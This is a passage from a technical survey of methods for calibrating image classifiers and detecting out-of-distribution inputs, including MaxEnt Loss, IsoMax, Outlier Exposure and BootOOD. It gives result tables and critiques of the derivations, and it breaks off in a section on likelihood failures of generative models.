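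Before training, the developer computes these averages from the labels and solves for the multipliers with Newton–Raphson, which takes little time on an ordinary processor. Training then proceeds as usual, with the multipliers fixed. For each small batch of images, the program computes the loss and updates the weights by gradient descent.

Neo and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images altered by 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and on Tiny ImageNet-C, which is made the same way. They also used three datasets with naturally occurring changes. One of these, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides that a network must classify by whether they show a tumour. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent and averaged over three runs.

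| Loss | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | ECE | Camelyon17: accuracy | ECE | Tiny ImageNet-C: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.9 | 14.5 | 81.7 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| Focal loss | 77.8 | 9.3 | 83.3 | 12.4 | 24.4 | 13.9 |
| MaxEnt, mean | 77.1 | 8.7 | 82.7 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 10.2 |
| MaxEnt, variance | 76.8 | 8.9 | 83.0 | 11.9 | 21.2 | 9.4 |
| MaxEnt, both | 76.6 | 11.5 | 83.4 | 8.3 | 22.6 | 10.5 |

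On CIFAR-10-C, the mean constraint lowers ECE from 14.5% to 8.7%, but focal loss alone accounts for 5.2 of those 5.8 points. Using both constraints on this dataset is worse than using neither. On Camelyon17, using both gives the best result, 8.3%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The improvement on Tiny ImageNet-C comes with a loss of up to 4 points of accuracy, which conflicts with the claim that the method does not sacrifice accuracy.

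The largest gain came on satellite photographs of buildings and land use. ECE was 39.8% with cross-entropy, 33.1% with focal loss and 4.6% with the variance constraint, which also gave slightly higher accuracy than the other two. An older loss that rewards agreement between accuracy and uncertainty reached 5.8%, so similar results are possible without the constraints.

All these test images belong to classes the network has learned, so the experiments measure calibration under covariate shift. A low ECE does not imply a high AUROC on unfamiliar classes. Neo and colleagues mention inputs from unknown classes as one form of OOD shift, but their main experiments include no such inputs and report neither AUROC nor FPR95. Anyone who wants to use MaxEnt Loss as a detector would need to test it separately.

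### Class numbers and multipliers

The average roll of a die is meaningful because its faces are numbers, but the average of classes such as "elephant" and "horse" is not. Renumbering the classes changes the constraint on the average without changing the task.

Suppose a camera trap photographs deer 70% of the time, foxes 20% and owls 10%. If the classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in that order, the average class number is 0.4. The maximum-entropy distribution with this mean has a multiplier λ of 1.06 and gives deer 68%, foxes 24% and owls 8%, close to the real frequencies. Swapping the numbers for deer and foxes raises the average to 0.9, although the photographs are the same. λ then falls to 0.15, and the distribution gives foxes 38%, deer 33% and owls 28%, so deer are no longer the most common animal.

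One could avoid this by constraining the probability of each class separately. The maximum-entropy solution would then be the class frequencies, however the classes are numbered.

Another difficulty is that MaxEnt Loss reduces to the focal loss it is built on when the dataset is balanced. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so its average class number is 4.5, the same as for the uniform distribution. The solution is therefore λ = 0, as with the fair die. The variance constraint and the combined version give zero multipliers for the same reason, so their constraint terms disappear too. Even if a random split left the classes slightly uneven, with an average of 4.51, λ would be only −0.0012.

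The reported results do not match this. On Tiny ImageNet-C, which is also balanced, the mean constraint has an ECE of 10.2% and focal loss has one of 13.9%, each with a standard error of 0.1 points. Either the multipliers in these runs were not zero, or the focal loss used for comparison had a different γ. The main text does not list the multipliers, so the cause of the gains on balanced data is unclear.

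Even when λ is not zero, the constraints have an odd effect in training. The averages m and c are constants, so they drop out of the gradient, and the two constraint terms together contribute

2λ Σₖ vₖ ∇pₖ

A positive λ therefore pushes every prediction towards the low-numbered classes, whatever the correct label is. As printed, the equation implies that adding the local constraint only doubles this push. But Neo and colleagues found that networks trained with only the global constraint were underconfident on mildly corrupted images, and that adding the local constraint improved calibration. It is hard to see how doubling the push would produce that improvement.

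Newton–Raphson finds the multiplier for which the distribution of highest entropy has the required average. The network's loss also contains cross-entropy, so it has a different optimum, and the same multiplier will not generally enforce the constraint there.

This makes it doubtful that the constraints explain the measurements, though it doesn't disprove the measurements themselves. A developer considering MaxEnt Loss has good reason to compare it with a well-tuned focal loss first.

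### Calibration under real changes

Neo and colleagues also combined their loss with temperature scaling. On Camelyon17, this lowered the ECE of the version with both constraints from 8.3% to 4.6%. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised the ECE of the mean version from 6.3% to 11.1%. They did not show the other losses with temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether a network trained with cross-entropy would have been calibrated as well if it had also been scaled.

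Roschewitz and colleagues tested this for other losses. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, including classifying mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of wild animals. The test images differed from the training images in ways that occur in practice, such as a new scanner or location. The training methods were cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, the confidence penalty, and the last two combined.

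Among networks trained from scratch, and without any adjustment after training, the combination of the confidence penalty and label smoothing was the best calibrated on changed images in seven of the eight tasks. In two tasks its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither component alone did this consistently. The chosen strengths may explain why the combination has a stronger effect. For ten classes, the probability of the correct class settles at 0.9996 with the confidence penalty alone, 0.955 with label smoothing alone, and 0.92 with both.

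Adjusting the outputs after training removed the advantage, and no loss then consistently did better than cross-entropy. The most reliable adjustment was temperature scaling fitted on ID images and about a tenth as many photographs of textures unrelated to the task. A developer can therefore get well-calibrated probabilities under covariate shift without retraining the network.

The texture photographs often made calibration worse on unchanged images. They also did not help ensembles. Calibrating each network on ID images alone before averaging the predictions worked better. The findings otherwise held for networks that started from large pretrained models, which were better calibrated to begin with.

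These results weaken the case for using entropy-raising losses to improve calibration. They provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar classes, because the study did not measure detection.

### IsoMax

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed a loss called IsoMax specifically for detection. In an ordinary classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. IsoMax instead gives each class a prototype, which is a learned point in feature space. The logit of a class is minus the distance dₖ between the image's features and the class's prototype, so the network predicts the class with the nearest prototype.

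During training, IsoMax multiplies all distances by a constant, the entropic scale E, normally 10:

pₖ = exp(−E dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−E dⱼ)

When the trained network classifies new images, the formula uses dₖ without the scale. The detection score is the negative entropy of the resulting probabilities, which Macêdo and colleagues call the entropic score.

Suppose the prototypes of two classes lie at distances 1 and 2 from an image. In training, the nearer class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995, so the loss is almost zero and moving the prototypes further apart would barely reduce it. At inference, the same distances give a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, with an entropy of 0.58 nats out of a possible 0.69. The network can therefore fit its labels with small differences in distance, which keeps the entropy of its predictions high after training.

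With more classes, the confidence falls further. If one prototype is at distance 1 and nine others are at distance 2, the nearest class has a probability of 0.23. Macêdo and colleagues accept this and argue that IsoMax should produce the lowest possible maximum probabilities instead of calibrated ones. A developer can use the unscaled distances for detection and another scale for the reported confidence, since the scale does not change which class is most probable.

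They connect these high entropies to Jaynes's principle, but the link is loose. Jaynes maximises entropy under constraints that represent information, whereas IsoMax minimises cross-entropy in training and then divides the logits by 10, which lowers the network's confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Macêdo and colleagues trained two kinds of network, DenseNet and ResNet, from scratch with each loss. The table shows AUROC, in percent, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images.

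| Network and ID dataset | Ordinary loss, highest probability | Ordinary loss, entropy | IsoMax, highest probability | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 83.9 | 85.3 |

In these tests, replacing the highest probability with entropy as the score added at most 2.3 points, whereas training with IsoMax without changing the score added between 5.1 and 12.6. Classification accuracy barely changed. For DenseNet, it fell from 95.4% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 77.5% on CIFAR-100.

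FPR95 improved less consistently. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it fell from 67% to 23% with entropy as the score. On CIFAR-100, it rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, even though AUROC improved by almost 7 points. IsoMax ranked ID images above the house numbers more often overall, but the lowest-scoring ID images still overlapped heavily with the house numbers.

The other OOD images in these tests came from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and the gains on them were even larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Older tests often used resized versions of these two sets that had visible artefacts, so the results on images of house numbers are the safer comparison.

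### How much of the gain comes from temperature?

Removing a scale of 10 is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 10, so a developer might get the same benefit from an ordinary network by changing its temperature.

With two classes, temperature cannot affect detection except through rounding, because at any temperature the entropy depends only on the difference between the two distances and rises as that difference shrinks.

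With more classes, temperature can change which of two images has the lower entropy and so looks more familiar. Suppose image A is at distance 1 from one prototype and 2 from nine others, while image B is at distance 1 from one prototype, 1.7 from a second and 6 from the remaining eight. At a scale of 10, the entropy depends mostly on how close the next-nearest prototypes are, and A has the lower entropy, 0.0045 nats against 0.0073 for B. Removing the scale, which is the same as setting it to 1, reverses the order. A's nine farther prototypes then all contribute substantially, and its entropy is 2.23 nats against 0.84 for B.

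Macêdo and colleagues found that when they kept the scale of 10 at inference, the entropies were as low as those of an ordinary network and the high detection performance disappeared. The weights are the same whether the scale is kept or removed, so temperature must cause the difference.

Using distances to prototypes improves detection even without a change of scale at inference. A network trained on house numbers with a scale of 1, which leaves nothing to change at inference, still detected OOD images better than one trained with the ordinary loss. A scale of 3 worked better than 1, and 10 worked better still, but larger values brought no clear improvement.

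Macêdo and colleagues argue that their method differs from temperature scaling because the network trains with the scale from the start and nobody has to tune it afterwards. But the scale does not let the network make any new predictions. Suppose one network is trained with a scale of 10, and a second has a scale of 1 but features and prototypes ten times as large. The second network's distances are also ten times as large, so the two have the same training loss. Dividing those distances by 10 at inference gives exactly the predictions that the first network makes once its scale is removed. The scale does change how training proceeds. Starting from the same weights, and with a penalty on large weights, a network with a scale of 10 can reach a low loss with much smaller distances, and it may learn different features.

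Measuring that difference would require training an ordinary network, dividing its logits by various temperatures and scoring the result with entropy. The closest comparison Macêdo and colleagues report is with ODIN, a post-hoc method that uses a temperature and also alters each image slightly before scoring it. They chose ODIN's settings using artificially perturbed images. The following results are AUROC percentages averaged over their three OOD datasets.

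| Network and ID dataset | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, ODIN | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 96.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Without retraining, ODIN achieves about 70% of IsoMax's improvement for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, but none of it for ResNet on the same data. This suggests that IsoMax does more than change the temperature, although ODIN is an imperfect stand-in for a temperature change alone because it also alters the images, which could help or hurt.

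IsoMax+, a later version included in Macêdo's 2022 thesis, offers another way to separate the two effects. It rescales the features and prototypes to length 1 before measuring distances, and multiplies the distances by a learned number and the entropic scale. Its detection score is the distance to the nearest prototype, and a smaller distance means a more familiar image.

This minimum-distance score uses information that the softmax function discards. If one image lies at distances 0.3 and 0.4 from two prototypes and another lies at 1.3 and 1.4, the difference is 0.1 for both, so their probabilities and entropies are identical at any temperature. Their nearest distances, 0.3 and 1.3, differ.

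Temperature cannot affect the ranking by minimum distance, because dividing every distance by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Any advantage of IsoMax+ with this score must come from the learned features or from the score itself. IsoMax+ with this score also no longer uses entropy for detection, even though its loss began as a way to raise entropy.

### Entropy of the weights

The weight-entropy method of de Mathelin and colleagues applies Jaynes's principle to a probability distribution over the network's weights. In the earlier linear example, the best spread √λ/a comes from minimising a²σ² − 2λ ln σ over the spread σ, where ln σ is the entropy of a normal distribution up to a constant. Each network drawn from the distribution may still be confident. If one network gives a lorry a 0.99 probability of being an elephant and another gives it a 0.99 probability of being a horse,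 both predictions have low entropy, but their average gives each animal a probability of about half. The confidence penalty and IsoMax, by contrast, raise the entropy of a single network's prediction.

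## Training for high entropy on outlier data

None of the losses in the previous section requires high entropy on a lorry, because training never includes one. A developer who has surrogate outliers can train for it directly. Each step uses a batch of labelled in-distribution (ID) images and a batch of outliers, which need no labels, and the loss has two parts:

L = (mean of −ln p(y) over ID images) + λ · (mean of D(p) over outliers)

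D(p) measures how far a prediction is from uniform, and λ sets the weight of the outlier term. After training, the detection score is again the entropy or the highest probability.

### Two measures of distance from uniform

D can be the KL divergence in either order. Minimising KL(p ‖ u), the "entropy term", maximises the entropy of p. KL(u ‖ p), the "uniform-target term", differs from the cross-entropy H(u, p) only by a constant, so minimising it is the same as ordinary classifier training with the uniform distribution as the label.

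The two terms treat confident predictions very differently. Softmax has the derivative ∂ ln pₖ/∂zⱼ = 1[k = j] − pⱼ, where the bracket is 1 if k = j and 0 otherwise. For the uniform-target term, this gives

∂/∂zⱼ [−(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ] = pⱼ − 1/K

and for the entropy term

∂/∂zⱼ [Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ] = pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H(p))

The table shows the results of these formulas for two predictions over ten classes, with the probability not assigned to the top class spread evenly over the other nine. The gradients are with respect to the top class's logit.

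| Top probability | Entropy term | Its gradient | Uniform-target term | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.80 | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.9991 | 2.29 | 0.0083 | 5.99 | 0.90 |

As the top probability approaches 1, the gradient of the entropy term goes to zero. The term can never exceed ln 10 = 2.30, so it has almost levelled off by then. The uniform-target term keeps growing, and its gradient for the top logit approaches 0.9. This difference matters most when fine-tuning a trained classifier, which may already be almost certain that a lorry is an elephant. The entropy term barely corrects that error, although training on less extreme outliers may still correct it through the shared weights.

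Papers often describe training with either KL(u ‖ p) or the cross-entropy H(u, p) as maximising entropy. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses the KL divergence. The Outlier Exposure method, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), uses the cross-entropy, which has the same gradient. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) also use the cross-entropy in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, where they call it the "entropic open-set loss" and acknowledge that it is not identical to entropy.

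A vanishing gradient does not necessarily make a loss term useless. *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati, 2019) describes a successor to Outlier Exposure that sums the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K. If only one class has a probability p above 1/K, the gradient for its logit is 2p(1 − p). This falls from 0.16 at p = 0.91 to 0.0018 at p = 0.9991, which is an even faster decline than that of the entropy gradient. Papadopoulos and colleagues still report that their method detected outliers better than Outlier Exposure. Their loss also includes a penalty that keeps the average confidence on ID images close to the training accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance used.

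### Confidence as a density ratio

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what a classifier trained with the uniform-target term would predict if it had unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit anything.

Let f_in(x) be the density of ID images at x and f_out(x) the density of surrogate outliers. Let q be the true class probabilities for ID images that look like x. The contribution of x to the expected loss is

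f_in(x) · H(q, p) + λ f_out(x) · H(u, p)

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so up to a constant factor this is a single cross-entropy with the target s·q + (1 − s)·u, where

s = r / (r + λ) and r = f_in(x) / f_out(x)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the ideal prediction is

pₖ = s·qₖ + (1 − s)/K

The classifier therefore outputs a mixture of its normal prediction and the uniform distribution, in proportions that depend on the density ratio r. If λ = 1 and the two sets are the same size, s is the probability that a training image at x came from the ID set.

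The entropy term also makes confidence depend on r. For an image with an unambiguous label, the term acts as the confidence penalty from the previous section with β = λ/r, so the ideal logit gap z satisfies p(y) · z = r/λ. The next table shows the ideal confidence for such an image with ten classes and λ = 1.

| Density ratio r | Uniform-target term | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
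| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 1/9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Both columns rank the images in the same order. The density ratio is the optimal score for telling two distributions apart, so no detector can improve on this ranking if every label is unambiguous and later OOD inputs come from the same distribution as the surrogates.

This optimality fails when labels are ambiguous. Suppose an ID image with r = 9 is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Its ideal confidence under the uniform-target term is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. A clearly labeled image with r = 1 has an ideal confidence of 0.55, so it appears more in-distribution even though it is far more likely to be an outlier.

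Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case. Photographs of one-euro coins show either the national side, which identifies the country, or the common side, which doesn't. A classifier that predicts the country should give a uniform prediction for the common side. If it is trained with poker chips as surrogate outliers, it learns to give them a uniform prediction too, so neither entropy nor confidence can separate common sides from chips. An extra "none of these" class would separate them easily.

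The formula also shows that the loss does not constrain the prediction where both densities are practically zero. Most unanticipated inputs lie in such regions, so the network's predictions for them depend on how it generalises.

### Narrow and broad sets of outliers

Lee and colleagues found that the benefit of this training depends on the choice of surrogates. They trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. Its FPR95 fell from 51% to 0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 54% to 0% on LSUN, neither of which it had seen in training. They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. Its FPR95 fell from 86% to 0.2% on new house numbers, but rose from 86% to 90% on Tiny ImageNet and from 86% to almost 90% on LSUN.

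The density ratio accounts for both results. When CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, r is low for other photographs, because CIFAR-10 contains varied objects and backgrounds and they resemble it much more than they resemble house numbers. When house numbers are the outliers, a photograph of a bedroom resembles the ID images more than the outliers, so r is high and training doesn't lower the network's confidence. But the formula doesn't predict that the classifier of house numbers would also learn to reject random noise, which resembles neither set.

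Lee and colleagues concluded that outliers should lie close to the in-distribution data. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, they scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, and the classifier remained overconfident in regions near the classes. When they placed 100 outliers in a square 40 units wide around the data, the classifier was confident only near the labelled points.

Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce such outliers for images. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real images. They trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as in-distribution but for which the classifier's predictions are nearly uniform. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to lower its confidence on the latest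 generated images.

With LSUN as the OOD test set, this lowered FPR95 from 86% to 61% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 54% to 1% for a house-number classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the settings for these results were tuned separately for each test set, using images from that set. They reran the published code with its default settings, using one network for all test sets, and then fine-tuned that network with real photographs as outliers. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent.

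| ID dataset | Ordinary classifier | With GAN images | GAN images, then real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

Real photographs therefore added much more than the generated images did.

Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021) also object, in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, that images at the edge of the ID distribution may not be OOD. If a generator imitated the ID images perfectly, r would be 1 everywhere, and the ideal confidence on every clearly labelled ID image would drop to 0.55. The generator must therefore come close to the ID data without reproducing it.

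### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced generated images with a large, varied set of real ones. They used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, for the CIFAR datasets, and photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet classes for Tiny ImageNet and the scenes of Places365. They fine-tuned most of the image classifiers for ten passes through the ID data, with λ = 0.5. They chose the settings without using any of the test sets.

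The average AUROC over all test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.5% to 90.6% on Places365. Results vary a great deal between individual pairs of datasets.

| ID dataset | OOD test images | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4 | 86.9 |
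| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-1K | 63.0 | 86.5 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The last two rows use the same network and training. The surrogates came from ImageNet, and AUROC rose by more than 23 points on other ImageNet photographs. It rose by less than 2 points on unfamiliar kinds of scene, which look more like the ID data than like the surrogates. The average is therefore a poor guide for a developer who expects near-OOD inputs.

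The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. When the researchers used classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 classes to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, from 78.5% to 85.1%. Fifty classes gave 85.3%, and adding more barely helped. In the main experiments, 50,000 of the 80 million images did almost as well as the larger samples. Using ID images distorted with noise as outliers did not improve detection of new kinds of outlier, because the network quickly learned to recognise the noise.

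Giving more weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest OOD images but made the network slightly worse at recognising simple ones such as noise.

After training with H(u, p), Hendrycks and colleagues got better results by using H(u, p) as the score instead of the highest probability. The average AUROC for Tiny ImageNet rose from 92.2% to 95.5%, and on random noise it rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. H(u, p) also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes.

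The method also works for text. Training a newsgroup-post classifier with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised average AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7%. Filtering the sentences to look more like the ID text improved detection considerably, since the network could otherwise tell the two apart by superficial cues.

### Effects on ID accuracy

Training a network to be uncertain about outliers might make it worse at its original task, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason to prefer post-hoc methods. The measured losses are small. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an error rate of 5.16% with ordinary training and 5.27% after fine-tuning with outliers. Training from scratch with outliers lowered the error rate to 4.26% and also gave better detection than fine-tuning, but took longer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with real outliers, accuracy rose by about 0.4 points for both classifiers.

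These results partly reflect the choice of λ, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to keep the effect on accuracy negligible. Other ways of training on outliers can lower accuracy more. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a method that trains an energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, to separate ID images from outliers. Fine-tuning with this method lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in the same tests.

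### What the network learns from outliers

A network can reach a low outlier loss without learning anything about unfamiliar classes. For instance, if the developer resizes the outliers and the ID images with different software, the network can tell them apart by traces of the resizing. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that this leads to almost perfect results in training but no benefit on new OOD images.

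Subtler differences between collections can have a similar effect. In their main experiments, the surrogates came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. They trained one network both to classify CIFAR-10 and, through a separate output, to predict whether an image came from CIFAR-10 or OpenImages. That output had an AUROC of 99.95% on new OpenImages photographs but only 68% on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary classifier's confidence reached 90%. When CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 the OOD one, the output's AUROC was 48%, slightly below chance. It had evidently learned to distinguish CIFAR images from OpenImages, which is little help in detecting a class that is missing from one CIFAR dataset and present in the other.

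Outlier Exposure avoids the worst of this problem because its single output reflects both the density ratio and the certainty about the class. Its FPR95 still improved little on near-OOD images.

| ID dataset | OOD test images | Ordinary training, FPR95 (%) | Outlier Exposure, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 63.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 |
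| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 80.8 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 |

Other ways of training on outlier data work about as well as training for high entropy. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra class for all outliers. They used the highest probability among the original classes as the score. Averaged over five combinations of ID data and surrogates, FPR95 was 61% with ordinary training, 19.5% with Outlier Exposure and 19.6% with the extra class. Combining a classifier with a separate ID-or-outlier output gave 18.4%. The outlier data therefore seem to matter much more than the form of the loss.

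Dhamija and colleagues argued against an extra class for unfamiliar inputs because it requires the features of all such inputs to lie in one region, whatever known class each input resembles. Their entropic open-set loss does not require this. If the logits are weighted sums of the features without added constants, features of zero make every logit zero and the prediction uniform. The loss therefore favours small features for outliers, although large features can also leave the logits at zero.

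Their second loss, Objectosphere, makes this explicit by pushing the features of outliers towards zero and those of ID images beyond a minimum length. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten Latin letters as outliers, and tested it on Devanagari characters. When the network was trained with an extra class for the letters, many Devanagari characters had features that overlapped with those of digits. Objectosphere separated them much more clearly. This supports constraining feature length, but the test was favourable because the training outliers and the test characters were both handwriting.

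### Overlap between surrogates and test images

A benchmark of unknown OOD inputs is only meaningful if the training outliers don't contain those inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images before using it. But CIFAR was drawn from that collection, so the collection probably still contains other pictures of the same classes.

This overlap may explain part of the gain on near-OOD images. With 80 Million Tiny Images as surrogates, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose by 5.4 points. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead, it rose by only 0.4 points, from 89.6% to 90.0%. The two studies used the same kind of network but different training procedures, so not all of the difference is due to overlap. But Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the somewhat better results with 80 Million Tiny Images to its shared origin with CIFAR. They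 chose OpenImages for their main tests because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

Outside a benchmark, overlap with future OOD inputs is an advantage, so a developer who expects lorries should include them among the outliers.

Surrogates that overlap with the ID classes do harm in either setting, and the size of the effect depends on the density ratio r. Suppose 10% of the surrogates are really ID images, spread evenly over ten classes, and the rest look nothing like them. For a typical ID image, r is then 10, and with λ = 1 the ideal confidence falls from 1 to 0.92. If that 10% consists entirely of dogs, r is 1 for dogs, and their ideal confidence falls to 0.55 while the other classes stay at 1. A large collection with a few ID images is therefore fairly safe, unless those images are concentrated in one class.

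### Unfamiliar objects within an image

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and an unfamiliar object may cover only a tiny part of an otherwise ordinary street scene. Averaging the entropy over the whole image would hide the object, so the detector needs a score for each pixel.

In 2021, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk retrained street-scene networks with an added loss that maximises entropy on pixels from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Entropy is also high at ordinary boundaries, such as the edge between road and pavement, where the label is uncertain. They therefore added a second, simpler classifier to discard high-entropy regions that are likely false alarms. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier segmentation model by Bevandić and colleagues has two outputs and predicts a uniform distribution on OOD data.

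### Outliers made from ID data

Mixing ID images avoids the need to collect outliers. *Mix-MaxEnt* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2021) blends two images from different classes and maximises the entropy of the prediction for the result, in order to surround each class with a region of high entropy. The older technique mixup also blends images, but it mixes their labels in the same proportion. For an even blend of a cat and a lorry, mixup's target has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, whereas Mix-MaxEnt pushes the entropy towards the maximum, 2.30 nats with ten classes.

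Pinto and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and uncertainty on OOD inputs. The proportions of the blend must matter, because a blend that is 95% cat still shows a cat, and a uniform target for it would conflict with the ordinary loss. Blends also cover only a small part of what a network may encounter. For example, a photograph of an unfamiliar animal does not look like two familiar animals overlaid.

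Zhao and colleagues search for outliers that the particular classifier gets wrong. Their method, FIG, repeatedly alters inputs, with some added randomness, to find ones expected to have low entropy under a trained classifier. It then fine-tunes the classifier to give them high entropy. The idea is sensible, but the printed derivation of the search contains an error. It relies on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits being at least as large as the sum of the logits, but for two logits of 5, the values are 5.7 and 10. The resulting formula even ranks these two equal logits, which have the highest possible entropy, above logits of 5 and 0. The reported detection results may still hold, but the derivation doesn't explain them.

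Later methods often create outlier features within the network instead of outlier images. Yang and colleagues name VOS and NPOS as examples. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent one, designed for near-OOD inputs. Yang and colleagues also mention MixOE and DOE, which extend Outlier Exposure by refining how it uses outliers.

BootOOD relies on neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages lie at roughly equal distances from a common centre. The method trains a classifier until it approaches this state, then mixes the features of images from different classes and treats the mixtures as outliers. A small auxiliary network helps train these mixtures to lie closer to the centre than real ID features, while the classifier continues to learn from ID images with its usual loss. After training, the developer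 discards the auxiliary network and uses an ordinary score, such as entropy or the length of the features.

The mixtures lie closer to the centre than real images do even before the network is trained for high entropy. With ten classes in the ideal arrangement, the angle between two class averages has a cosine of −1/9, so an even mixture of two classes lies at √((1 − 1/9)/2) = 0.67 times a class average's distance from the centre. Training for high entropy can widen this gap, and it can also change the features of real images.

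Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat post-hoc methods and earlier training methods that use no outlier data on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and was competitive with the best methods that use real outliers. ID accuracy stayed the same or improved. These results would be a substantial advantage for a developer who cannot collect suitable outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that collecting them involves scraping, curating or downloading data.

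However, mixing features cannot add information that the features lack. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, dogs had almost the same features as cats. Pushing mixtures of cats and vehicles towards the centre would not directly train the network to separate dogs from cats.

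## Likelihood and entropy in deep generative models

A deep generative model learns the distribution of whole images without labels, whereas a classifier can discard details that its labels don't require. The developer trains the generative model as an auxiliary network and leaves the classifier unchanged.

Many generative models can compute the likelihood of an image x, the density p(x) they assign to it. Training raises the average ln p(x) over the in-distribution (ID) images. Since the density must integrate to 1, raising it there should lower it elsewhere. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model to reject inputs with low density, and a workshop panel discussed the same idea as late as 2017.

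### The likelihood failure

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this expectation and found the opposite. Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z, which should follow a standard normal distribution. The likelihood then has two parts:

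ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

The second part, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow's training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
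| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
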